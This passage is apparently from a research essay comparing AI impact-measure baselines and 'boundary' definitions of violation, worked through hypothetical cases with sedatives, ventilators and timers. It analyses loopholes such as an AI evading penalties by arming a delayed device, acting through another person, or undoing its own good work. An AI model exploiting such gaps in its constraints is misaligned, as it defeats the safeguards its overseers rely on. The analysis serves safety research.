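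Krakovna and colleagues favoured the stepwise baseline with either of the two better measures. Krakovna later traced the red-light problem to a trade-off. Penalising the agent in advance for a delayed effect leaves it no reason to stop that effect. The inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to stop the effect, but also a reason to break the vase it has rescued.

Besides changing the task reward, Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward. Once the agent rescues the vase, the new baseline starts from a world where the vase is safe. The agent can still undo anything it did on the way to the next reward. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements. In the comments, Stuart Armstrong objects that the stepwise penalty is also inconsistent over time, so an agent may later act against its earlier plan.

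Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph of the task to decide which effects the agent may offset. The consequences of success are the variables that arrows from the goal point to. The agent should not offset these, but it may offset everything else. This method works only for tasks with a distinct goal state, and Lindner and colleagues leave other tasks as an open problem.

The problem remains. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline. Marklund and colleagues mention a different reference point, proposed by Vanessa Kosoy in 2021: how well an agent would be expected to do if it passed every decision to a human. That might help where idleness is dangerous, as in a moving car, but it measures performance and doesn't determine when an agent should undo its own acts.

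### The antidote

Suppose an AI confuses two patients and injects the wrong one with a sedative. It notices at once and has an antidote, which requires a second injection. The patient is unconscious, so nobody can ask her. Most people would want the AI to give her the antidote.

An inaction baseline gives the AI a reason to administer the antidote. If the AI had done nothing, she would be awake, so a penalty on the distance between her actual state and that one is 1 while she sleeps and 0 once the antidote has worked. If the penalty instead counts crossings, where a crossing is one use of the bypass, the sedative makes the count 1. The antidote enters by the same route and raises it to 2, so an AI minimizing the count leaves her asleep.

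Counting bits gives the same result. Suppose the antidote wakes her with probability 0.9, and she would otherwise wake with probability 0.1. Each injection then has an influence of 2.536 bits compared with not giving it, and the antidote doubles the total to 5.07 bits. The antidote counts as a violation even though it is good for her, since *Boundary Violations vs Boundary Dissolution* counts even harmless saline as one. If the designers forbid crossings instead of penalizing them, the AI is not allowed to give the antidote.

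The difference is that a crossing is an event, which the AI can't undo by restoring an earlier state. Suppose a woman has swallowed poison and asks the AI to treat her, and the AI earns its reward once the treatment works. If the AI did nothing, she would fall into a coma. A penalty on every difference from that outcome would grow with each hour she stays awake, and the AI could stop it growing by poisoning her again. A count of crossings gives the AI no such reason to poison her, because doing so would add 1 to the count. The treatment would add nothing if the definition makes room for consent.

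So a count of crossings behaves like the stepwise baseline, which penalizes each change only once. It removes the motive to undo good work, but also the motive to repair mistakes.

Some of this depends on how one combines the values from each step, which Critch leaves open. If the penalty is the largest value at any step, the antidote adds nothing to it, because the maximum is still 2.536 bits. But further doses of sedative would also add nothing, however many were given.

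One could also subtract a crossing that reverses an earlier one, so that the sedative and the antidote add up to 0. But an AI that sedates a woman every evening, searches her house and wakes her before breakfast would also score 0. Counting the hours she spends asleep would make the score nonzero, but this count again measures the distance from a world in which she is awake.

Recognising a reversal also requires knowing what it restores. Suppose the AI gave the sedative at nine and notices its mistake at midnight. Waking her would return her to how she was at nine, but without the sedative she would probably be asleep by now. The starting-state and inaction baselines give different answers here, and the inaction baseline seems right.

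Lindner and colleagues' causal proposal gives good results in both cases. The first patient's sleep isn't a consequence of treating the other patient successfully, so the AI may undo it. The poisoned woman's recovery is a consequence of success, so the AI must leave it alone. However, the graph only identifies which differences the AI may undo. A baseline still determines which state counts as having undone them.

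davidad's definition deals with the antidote more easily. Suppose his model of a typical person expects her to answer nine questions out of ten. Under the sedative she answers none, and each silence surprises the model by 3.32 bits more than it would surprise a model that knew about the drug. The antidote brings this gap back to 0. Giving the antidote therefore lowers the prediction error, so it doesn't pierce her boundary. The responsiveness test also permits it, because she responds again afterwards.

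Whether the AI has a reason to give the antidote depends on what we compare its actions with. If we compare each act with not doing it, the AI is allowed to give the antidote but gets no credit for it. davidad seems to mean this version in the discussion of *agent membranes and formalizing safety*, where he says that omitting a beneficial action "is not a counterfactual impact". If we instead compare everything the AI has done with a world in which it never acted, the sedative counts against it until she wakes, so it has a reason to wake her.

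### Someone else with a syringe

A visitor is about to inject the patient with something she hasn't agreed to. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, the environment is everything outside her, so an injection by the visitor adds to infiltration just as one by the AI would. An AI that must keep total infiltration low therefore has a reason to stop him, which might be good in this case.

But it has the same reason to stop a dentist. The surgeon in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, whose patient has agreed to the operation, raises the same problem as the sushi example. A consent rule would exempt the operation, but not the many small leaks to which nobody consents. One reader of that exchange asks whether the carbon dioxide in his breath is acceptable, and how much alcohol in it would be.

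The AI also doesn't have to wait for a needle. Suppose that insects, viruses and careless people would cross the patient's boundary 30 times in an ordinary year. The AI might prevent 10 of these crossings by standing guard, and it could prevent all 30 by sealing her in a sterile room. Building the room adds no infiltration, because the walls never touch her. Researchers who study impact measures call an agent "clingy" if it stops other people's side effects as well as its own.

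Advice on protecting boundaries can easily lead to interference. *Protecting agent boundaries* gives the example of a cat that is stabbed only if there is a sword, the sword meets the cat, and the cat fails to defend itself. One can protect the cat at any of these stages, and the post lists ways human societies do this, including restrictions on weapons, predictive policing and, in fiction, getting rid of potential psychopaths. For AI, it mostly emphasises helping people defend themselves. A penalty on total infiltration doesn't favour that method over the others, so an AI would choose whichever worked best. One commenter notes that the easiest defence to certify formally is to enclose something in impenetrable matter.

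The AI might also violate one boundary to protect others. If the visitor has syringes for two patients, the AI could prevent two violations by committing one, sedating him from behind. In the comments on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, one participant wonders whether the theory needs a rule to "minimize net boundary violations", but dislikes how close this comes to utilitarianism. The compilation also quotes two aims of davidad's from 2023 that differ on this point. In January his favourite goal for an AI was to defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings, which gives it a reason to police others. By August he intended to keep a superhuman AI in a box and take from it only plans that verifiably don't violate human boundaries, which limits the AI's own plans.

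Definitions based on a person's condition have the same problem if they cover everyone's acts. People who are asleep don't respond to messages, so an AI that had to keep the number of unresponsive people low would wake them every night. If it had to keep the total prediction error low, it would make the contrarian less unusual.

Counting only the AI's own influence removes the motive to police others, but then one has to separate that influence from everyone else's. Let $T$ be the visitor's decision, and suppose that he and the AI each inject the patient on half of all days, independently, and that either dose sends her to sleep. The total information can be divided in two ways:

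$$I(V; D, T) = I(V; D) + I(V; T \mid D) = I(V; T) + I(V; D \mid T)$$

The total is 0.811 bits. If we count the AI first, its share is $I(V;D)$, or 0.311 bits. If we count the visitor first, the AI's share is $I(V; D \mid T)$, or 0.5 bits. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives the AI 0.406 bits, half the total. This is fair in a sense, but it compares what we learn from the AI's decision with and without knowing the visitor's, and it still depends on how often each of them acts.

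The visitor may also respond to the AI. Suppose he injects the patient with probability 0.5 if the AI says nothing, 0.9 if it urges him on and 0.1 if it warns him that the drug is dangerous. If the definition excludes influence that passes through another person's decision, urging him on doesn't count against the AI, and the AI can get other people to inject patients for it. If the definition includes that influence, applying it requires comparing what he does with what he would have done otherwise. Compared with silence, urging him on adds 0.4 expected crossings and warning him removes 0.4.

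A penalty on every difference would penalize the warning and the urging alike, so the AI would do best to say nothing. A penalty on increases alone would penalize only the urging. The same choice, between penalizing differences and penalizing losses, came up in the gridworlds. Both penalties use inaction, here silence, as the baseline. If the AI's job is to warn people, one might use the warning as the baseline instead, and then silence adds 0.4.

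### A timer

If the AI arms a device on Monday that will inject the patient on Tuesday, a stepwise baseline without rollouts never penalizes the AI for the injection, just as it does not penalize the AI for breaking the vase dropped from a tall building.

Infiltration does better because it registers the violation when it happens. If the AI arms the device half the time and the drug always works, infiltration is 0 on Monday and 1 bit on Tuesday, when anyone who knows whether the device is armed can predict her next state. However, the formula attributes the violation to the environment as a whole.

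Now suppose the designers try to penalize the AI only for its own influence by measuring, at each step, how much its present decision affects her next state. On Monday, its decision affects the device but not her. On Tuesday, the device affects her, but the AI's decisions that day don't. The measured effect is 0 on both days, so the AI could do all its injecting by timer without being penalized. A discounted average of infiltration has the same problem to a lesser degree. If each day counts for 10% less than the day before, the penalty for an injection in 30 days' time is about 4% of the penalty for one today.

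To attribute Tuesday's injection to Monday's decision, one has to assume something about what the AI does in between, since it could go back and disarm the device. The possible charges, in crossings, are as follows:

| How the AI's share is calculated | Arms the device and leaves it | Arms it, then disarms it |
|---|---|---|
| From each step to the next | 0 | 0 |
| Looking ahead with the AI idle, counting only added crossings | 1 | 1 |
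| Looking ahead with the AI idle, counting every difference | 1 | 2 |
| Compared with an AI that never acted | 1 | 0 |

The two middle rows repeat the red-light problem. The AI is penalized when it arms the device, so it gains nothing by disarming it, and if every difference counts, it is penalized again for doing so. The AI has a reason to go back and disarm the device only in the last row, which uses the inaction baseline.

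Lindner and colleagues also criticise forecasts that assume the agent will stay idle after acting. If an agent jumps, such a forecast can't include its landing, because it assumes the agent does nothing after leaving the ground. They suggest assuming instead that the agent will follow its current policy. An AI that was going to disarm the device would then incur no penalty for arming it. But an agent could also reduce its penalty for rescuing the vase by planning to break it afterwards, so this change brings back bad offsetting.

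A plain count of everyone's crossings avoids the problem of attribution. The count is 1 if the device goes off and 0 if it doesn't, so the AI has a reason to disarm it, at least until the needle goes in. The AI has the same reason to search the building for other people's devices.

### The definitions side by side

The table shows what an AI would have reason to do under each definition if it tried to keep the stated quantity low. Designers would probably want the answers to be no, yes, no and yes, though many would like the AI to stop at least some other people.

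Only the last row has this pattern. It uses davidad's definition, which leaves the comparison unspecified, and compares against the inaction baseline. The baseline keeps other people's acts from being counted, and the model of a typical person makes sedating someone count as worse than waking her. But this version fails in a case that made boundaries attractive. If a careless nurse would have given the same sedative a minute later, the AI's dose adds hardly anything to the error, so the AI is barely penalized for it.

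| Quantity the AI keeps low | Undo its own good work? | Repair its own mistake? | Police other people? | Disarm its own timer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the starting state | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distance from the inaction state, counting every difference | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Distance from the stepwise-inaction state, with rollouts | No | No | No | No |
| Crossings by anyone | No | No | Yes | Yes |
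| The AI's own influence from each step to the next | No | No | No | No |
| Total prediction error | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Increase in prediction error over a world in which the AI never acted | No | Yes | No | Yes |

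## If a reference is needed, can the boundary supply it?

Someone who favours boundaries could accept that a definition of violation needs a reference but deny that the choice of reference is arbitrary. They could argue that the boundary determines the reference, because the AI's conduct should be compared with the AI staying on its own side. Researchers who define harm have had to specify such a comparison explicitly, so their work shows what the boundary would have to supply.

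### Harm compared with what?

The most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy is the counterfactual comparative account. An action harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. Richens and colleagues turn this into a formula, but they replace the vague idea of not performing the action with a named default action $\bar a$. If the agent does $a$ and the outcome is $y$, the harm is

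$$h(a,y) = \sum_{y^*} \Pr(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar a, y^*) - U(a, y)\}$$

Here $y^*$ is an outcome the default action might have had, and $U$ is how much the affected person values each combination of action and outcome. Because of the maximum, a comparison counts only if the default would have left her better off.

In their example, Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs, although he would be happy to have them. Let $U$ be 1 if he has clubs and 0 if he doesn't. If Alice's default is to keep the clubs, she has followed it, and the harm is 0. But if Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, her default is to hand them over, and the harm is 1. The harm differs even though Alice withholds the clubs and Bob goes without them in both cases.

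Richens and colleagues treat the default as one of the inputs to any question about harm, along with a causal model, the person's utility function and, optionally, a set of causal paths to count. They give no general method for choosing the default. They compare this to a drug trial, in which the size of a treatment's effect depends on what the control group receives, and the definition of an effect doesn't determine what the group should receive. They think people can ask whether a treatment was effective without mentioning a comparison only because the context supplies one.

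The examples suggest that the default is whatever the agent ought to do, but duty doesn't always give the right default. A passer-by with no duty of care who lets a patient die does no harm by this measure, though Richens and colleagues add that his conduct may still be reprehensible. But suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and gives a patient a drug, and she dies of an allergic reaction. If the default is the treatment the guidelines require, the harm is 0, even though the drug killed her. Richens and colleagues use no treatment as the default here, because the question is whether the drug harmed her, not whether the doctor did his job.

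In work from 2022, Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern use a default utility for the affected person as the reference. An outcome is bad if it falls below that level. Roughly, an action harms the person if it causes a bad outcome when some alternative would have led to a better one. Bob's default utility is presumably 0 if the clubs would have been a present and 1 if he has paid for them, which gives the same two verdicts. Someone still has to decide how well off Bob should normally be, instead of how Alice should normally act.

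That might suit a boundary theory, which also starts from the affected person. But Richens and colleagues point out that the default utility varies from case to case. In one of their examples, a thief takes half of a lottery winner's jackpot. The winner is still rich, so the theft counts as harm only if his default utility rose when he won. The natural explanation is that the money had become his, and a boundary that included property would account for that.

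Even with the default settled, the choice of causal paths can change the answer. Suppose Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so the total harm is 0. But if we hold fixed that Eve didn't actually steal them, the direct harm is 1. Direct harm is also the right measure for an AI that sedates a patient just before a careless nurse would have.

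But direct harm isn't always what people care about. Richens and colleagues compare two stories with the same causal model. In one, Alice steals one dollar from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing two. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't reach him, shoots him to spare him the pain. They use direct harm for the theft, so Alice harmed Bob, and total harm for the shooting, so she didn't. A boundary definition would count both acts as crossings. That seems correct but limited, since one can think that the shot crossed Bob's boundary and that Alice was right to fire it.

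### Individual sovereignty

In a follow-up to the post in which he defines boundaries, Critch writes that you define a counterfactual by picking out part of a system and asking what would happen if that part were different and everything else worked as usual. A boundary helps pick out the part. If we want to know what an AI did to someone, we change the AI's actions and leave the rest alone. But the boundary doesn't determine what to change those actions to.

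A commenter under the post claims that "membranes" can provide a default, which Richens and colleagues admit they have no general way to choose. The commenter is apparently Lakin, who, posting as Chipmonk (2023), often uses that term for boundaries. The commenter starts from the premise that it is unworkable to rely on forcing people to do things they haven't agreed to. Neither Alice nor Bob can control what the other does or observe what the other experiences. The commenter calls this "individual sovereignty". By default, then, all Alice can do is "mind her own business". People add to this default by making agreements, which are finite in number and limited in scope.

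In the formula for harm, $\bar a$ would be whatever the agent has agreed to do or, if the agent has agreed to nothing, leaving the other person alone. This distinguishes the shop, which agreed to sell the golf clubs, from a friend with spare clubs, who agreed to nothing. Similarly, if a man has a heart attack, a nearby doctor who has contracted to treat him and doesn't has harmed him, but a nearby mule farmer who fails to save him has not.

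Some countries have duty-to-rescue laws, which require people to help others nearby who are in trouble. According to the comment, these are agreements too, because everyone "agrees" to them by living in the society. The quotation marks are in the original, and they are justified. If living somewhere counts as agreeing to its laws, then a law that ordered everyone to take a sedative would count as everyone's consent to being sedated. The sovereignty default was supposed to protect people from that. It would be sensible to add a rule that agreements of this kind can create duties to help but can't let others interfere with anyone's body, but someone would have to add it, because it isn't part of the idea of an agreement.

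The premise that Alice can't control Bob has a deeper problem when the agent is an AI. It is roughly true of two ordinary people but false of an AI that can drug Bob, and that is exactly why we need a definition of violation. In a related discussion, someone defending the same idea considers whether a person could draw his boundary around somebody else and claim to rule her. He answers that nobody naturally has sovereignty over another person, partly because she would probably fight back. But she would lose against a much stronger AI. The premise therefore has to be that an AI isn't allowed to control people, whether or not it can. This is a good principle, but it doesn't follow from the causal facts.

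### Withholding a cure

A default matters most for omissions, because a rule without one couldn't distinguish drugging a person from leaving her alone. davidad was asked about a related case, whether someone who has a cure and doesn't share it with a dying person pierces that person's boundary. He answers that this is definitely not a violation, because failing to help has no counterfactual impact.

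davidad's own definition gives that verdict only if withholding the cure is already the default. Suppose an infection is about to silence a patient as completely as the sedative did in the antidote example. Withholding the cure adds 3.32 bits of prediction error per unanswered question if the baseline is giving it, and none if the baseline is withholding it.

A participant in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* asks whether davidad would say the same if the disease were about to violate the boundary and the cure would prevent it. A believer in individual sovereignty would have to say yes, because the disease, not the AI, crosses the patient's boundary, and the AI never promised to protect her. This answer is at least consistent, and it avoids giving the AI a reason to police every source of danger.

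It also leaves a lot out. According to *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*, davidad hopes boundaries could provide a minimal morality for the first AI systems. ("MVP" is short for minimum viable product, the simplest version of something that is good enough to use.) He would add other goals separately, and if curing people were one of them, the AI might give the patient the cure. Without that goal, it would let her die and commit no violation.

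### Switching off life support

Suppose an AI runs a ventilator for a patient who can't breathe on her own. It stops the machine, and she dies. If stopping the machine is an act, the AI killed her. But if stopping returns things to the default, the AI only ceased to help, and by davidad's reasoning about the cure it had no impact on her. With life worth 1 and death 0, the formula for harm gives 1 if the default is to keep the machine running and 0 if the default is to leave it off.

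Asking whether the AI did anything doesn't help. One ventilator might run until it receives a command to stop, while another shuts down unless a command to continue arrives every minute. The AI can kill the patient by sending a command to the first or by sending nothing to the second. She suffocates either way, and it would be absurd if the AI had wronged her only when the engineers chose the first design.

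Asking what crosses her boundary gives a clearer answer, but a bad one. The ventilator pushes air into her lungs without going through her senses, so the AI crosses her boundary with every breath. If the default is that nothing crosses, stopping the machine restores the default. One could avoid this result by treating the ventilator as part of her, as many people would treat a pacemaker. The AI's command to stop it would then come from outside and disable part of her. But the air, the tube and the patient are the same on either description, so choosing where to draw the boundary means deciding whether she is entitled to rely on the machine, which the boundary was supposed to settle.

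Agreements provide a much better reference. If the patient or the hospital arranged for the AI to run the ventilator, its default is to keep running it, and stopping is a violation with either kind of machine. If she has since asked to have it switched off, continuing is the violation. These verdicts seem right, and they reverse when they should. But the agreement supplies the reference, and the boundary determines only that her agreement is the one that counts.

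The closest published case is on a larger scale. In the comments on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, a critic imagines an AI that automates the whole economy and waits until people have lost the ability to run it themselves. The AI then stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive and watches them die. The critic argues that this would be evil even though it would respect everyone's boundaries.

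A reply tentatively suggests that the AI would be stealing. When Alice makes Bob a promise, she in effect gives him a piece of herself, and he plans his life around it. If she then takes it back on terms that weren't in the agreement, she has taken something that belonged to him. By the same reasoning, an AI that promises to support people and then stops has violated their membranes.

This is an attractive account of promises, but it makes the boundary depend on the agreement. Bob's membrane grows when Alice makes her promise, so we have to know what she promised before we can tell where his membrane lies. An AI could also easily avoid this constraint by promising nothing. It could run the farms and power stations without committing to continue, and under the sovereignty default it could stop whenever it liked. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad hopes for an injunction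 against excluding people from cooperation. That might cover this case, but he hasn't formalized it.

The old inaction baseline handles the economy better. If the AI had never acted, people would still know how to grow food and generate electricity, so their deaths count as a difference the AI made. The comparison can also work for the ventilator, since without the AI the hospital would probably have used an ordinary controller. It fails if only the AI could have kept the patient alive, because she would have died sooner without it. An agreement could still protect her in that case, so each default covers a case the other misses.

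### Narrow boundaries and wide ones

Some of these difficulties would disappear if a person's boundary included her food supply, her ventilator and the promises other people have made to her, because an AI that interfered with them would then be crossing it. But the critic was thinking of this remedy when suspecting that every membrane would be either too narrow or too wide.

As problems for a narrow membrane, participants mention isolating someone or killing her family. The critic caricatures a wide membrane by imagining a man who says his membrane is his entire state, by which the critic later explained he meant a US state. Less absurd versions have the same problem. If a baker's membrane includes her livelihood, a rival violates it by opening a shop across the road. We could say that she implicitly accepted competition when she went into business, but we would then need to say something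 similar about the neighbour who cooks with garlic and the friend who moves away. Once the membrane encloses everything that matters to her, every influence on her crosses it, so only the list of things she has implicitly accepted separates permitted influences from violations.

One participant replies that a wide membrane may well prove absurd, but nobody has shown this yet. He takes "state" to mean a person's entire physical condition, and doesn't find it strange to protect all of that. The remaining task is to work out which interactions the person would accept, given the kind of being she is, much as an immune system distinguishes what it tolerates from what it attacks. He doubts that anyone can do this without finding out her extrapolated volition, roughly what she would want if she knew more and had thought about it longer. Membranes would be one necessary part of that calculation.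 This is a reasonable research programme, but it gives the critic most of what he asked for, since a prediction of what she would accept is a form of implied consent. It also means giving up Critch's hope of making boundaries more fundamental than preferences.

Another proposal in the discussion is to take a weighted total over many membranes instead of looking for one correct one. Friends, families and companies would each have a membrane, and individual people would get most of the weight. Somebody asks why the designers shouldn't simply write individual humans into the definition, and the reply is that this could leave out dogs, or people outside the group the designers chose to protect. That is a fair worry about a fixed list, but the proposal also needs a way to choose the weights.

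Another commenter thinks that patching a narrow membrane is hopeless if the AI wants to hurt the person inside, because a cleverer AI would find gaps that humans had missed. He would rather give each person a meaningful say over which preferences *about her* an AI may adopt, so that the AI never wants to hurt her. This moves the boundary from her body to the AI's goals. It might protect her better than any barrier around her, but it also makes her consent part of the AI's design and does little to define which of the AI's acts are crossings.

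The most convincing reply is to accept a narrow membrane and claim less for it. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* describes preserving membranes as bare minimum safety, which doesn't guarantee anyone good outcomes in the outside world. A rule against entering people's bodies can be worth having even if it permits other harms, just as a law against burglary is useful although it does nothing about fraud. But most of the hard cases in this section fall outside the rule.

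### Less arbitrary than doing nothing?

Minding one's own business is often a better default than idleness. In the table, "idle" means the AI sends no commands from this moment on.

| What the AI does | Does it depart from idleness? | Does it depart from sovereignty plus agreements? |
|---|---|---|
| Sedates a patient without asking | Yes | Yes |
| Sedates a patient who has asked for it | Yes | No |
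| Keeps a cure from a stranger | No | No |
| Keeps a cure from a patient it has agreed to treat | No | Yes |
| Stops a ventilator it has agreed to run | Only if the machine needs a command to stop | Yes |
| Lets a moving car roll on into a pedestrian | No | Yes |
| Stops running an economy that people depend on, having promised nothing | No | No |

The advantage is clearest when an AI drives a car. Someone has to define what doing nothing means for the AI, and the usual definitions lead to a crash. "Not driving into people" has a definite meaning at any speed. It describes what happens to the pedestrian, so it doesn't depend on which signals the car needs to keep moving.

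However, the AI could avoid the pedestrian either by braking or by steering around her, and the two might have very different effects on the passengers. We can judge whether the AI crossed her boundary without choosing between them, but the formula for harm needs a single $\bar a$, or at least a probability for each. Taking the largest harm over all the acts that cross no boundary would bring back the problem of omission. Offering Bob the golf clubs crosses no boundary, since he is free to refuse them, so Alice would count as harming him if she kept them.

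A rule against crossing boundaries therefore doesn't make withholding the default. Making it the default requires the further claim that people owe each other only what they have agreed to. William D'Alessandro, replying to Lakin in another discussion, observes that an ethics of this sort has a lot in common with the libertarian tradition, which philosophers have debated at least since Robert Nozick's work in the 1970s. Someone who thinks we all owe an easy rescue to a drowning child could accept exactly the same boundaries and still reject withholding as the default.

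D'Alessandro also recommends the literature on republicanism, particularly its distinction between interference and domination. You dominate someone if you can interfere with her as you please, even if you never do. An AI that runs a patient's ventilator with no obligation to continue dominates her, and so does one that holds a syringe it has never used. Under the sovereignty default, neither AI is at fault until it acts, while a republican would object from the start. A defender of the default could still agree with the republican on where the patient's boundary is and on every arrow in the diagram.

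Consent also leaves gaps that a boundary can't fill. In Critch's example, you let an electrician into your home to repair the wiring. If he joins in your phone call with a joke, you can laugh it off. If he uses your broken thermostat to send your mother emails from your account, he has gone beyond what you agreed to, although he has touched only electrical equipment. You mentioned neither possibility when you hired him, so telling the harmless act from the violation requires some idea of what the job was for and what you would have minded.

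With an unconscious patient, there may be no agreement to interpret. Suppose an AI finds her not breathing and connects her to a ventilator without being asked. If we apply the sovereignty default strictly, connecting her is a violation but disconnecting her an hour later is not. To reverse those verdicts, we have to presume something about her preferences, namely that she would have agreed to the treatment.
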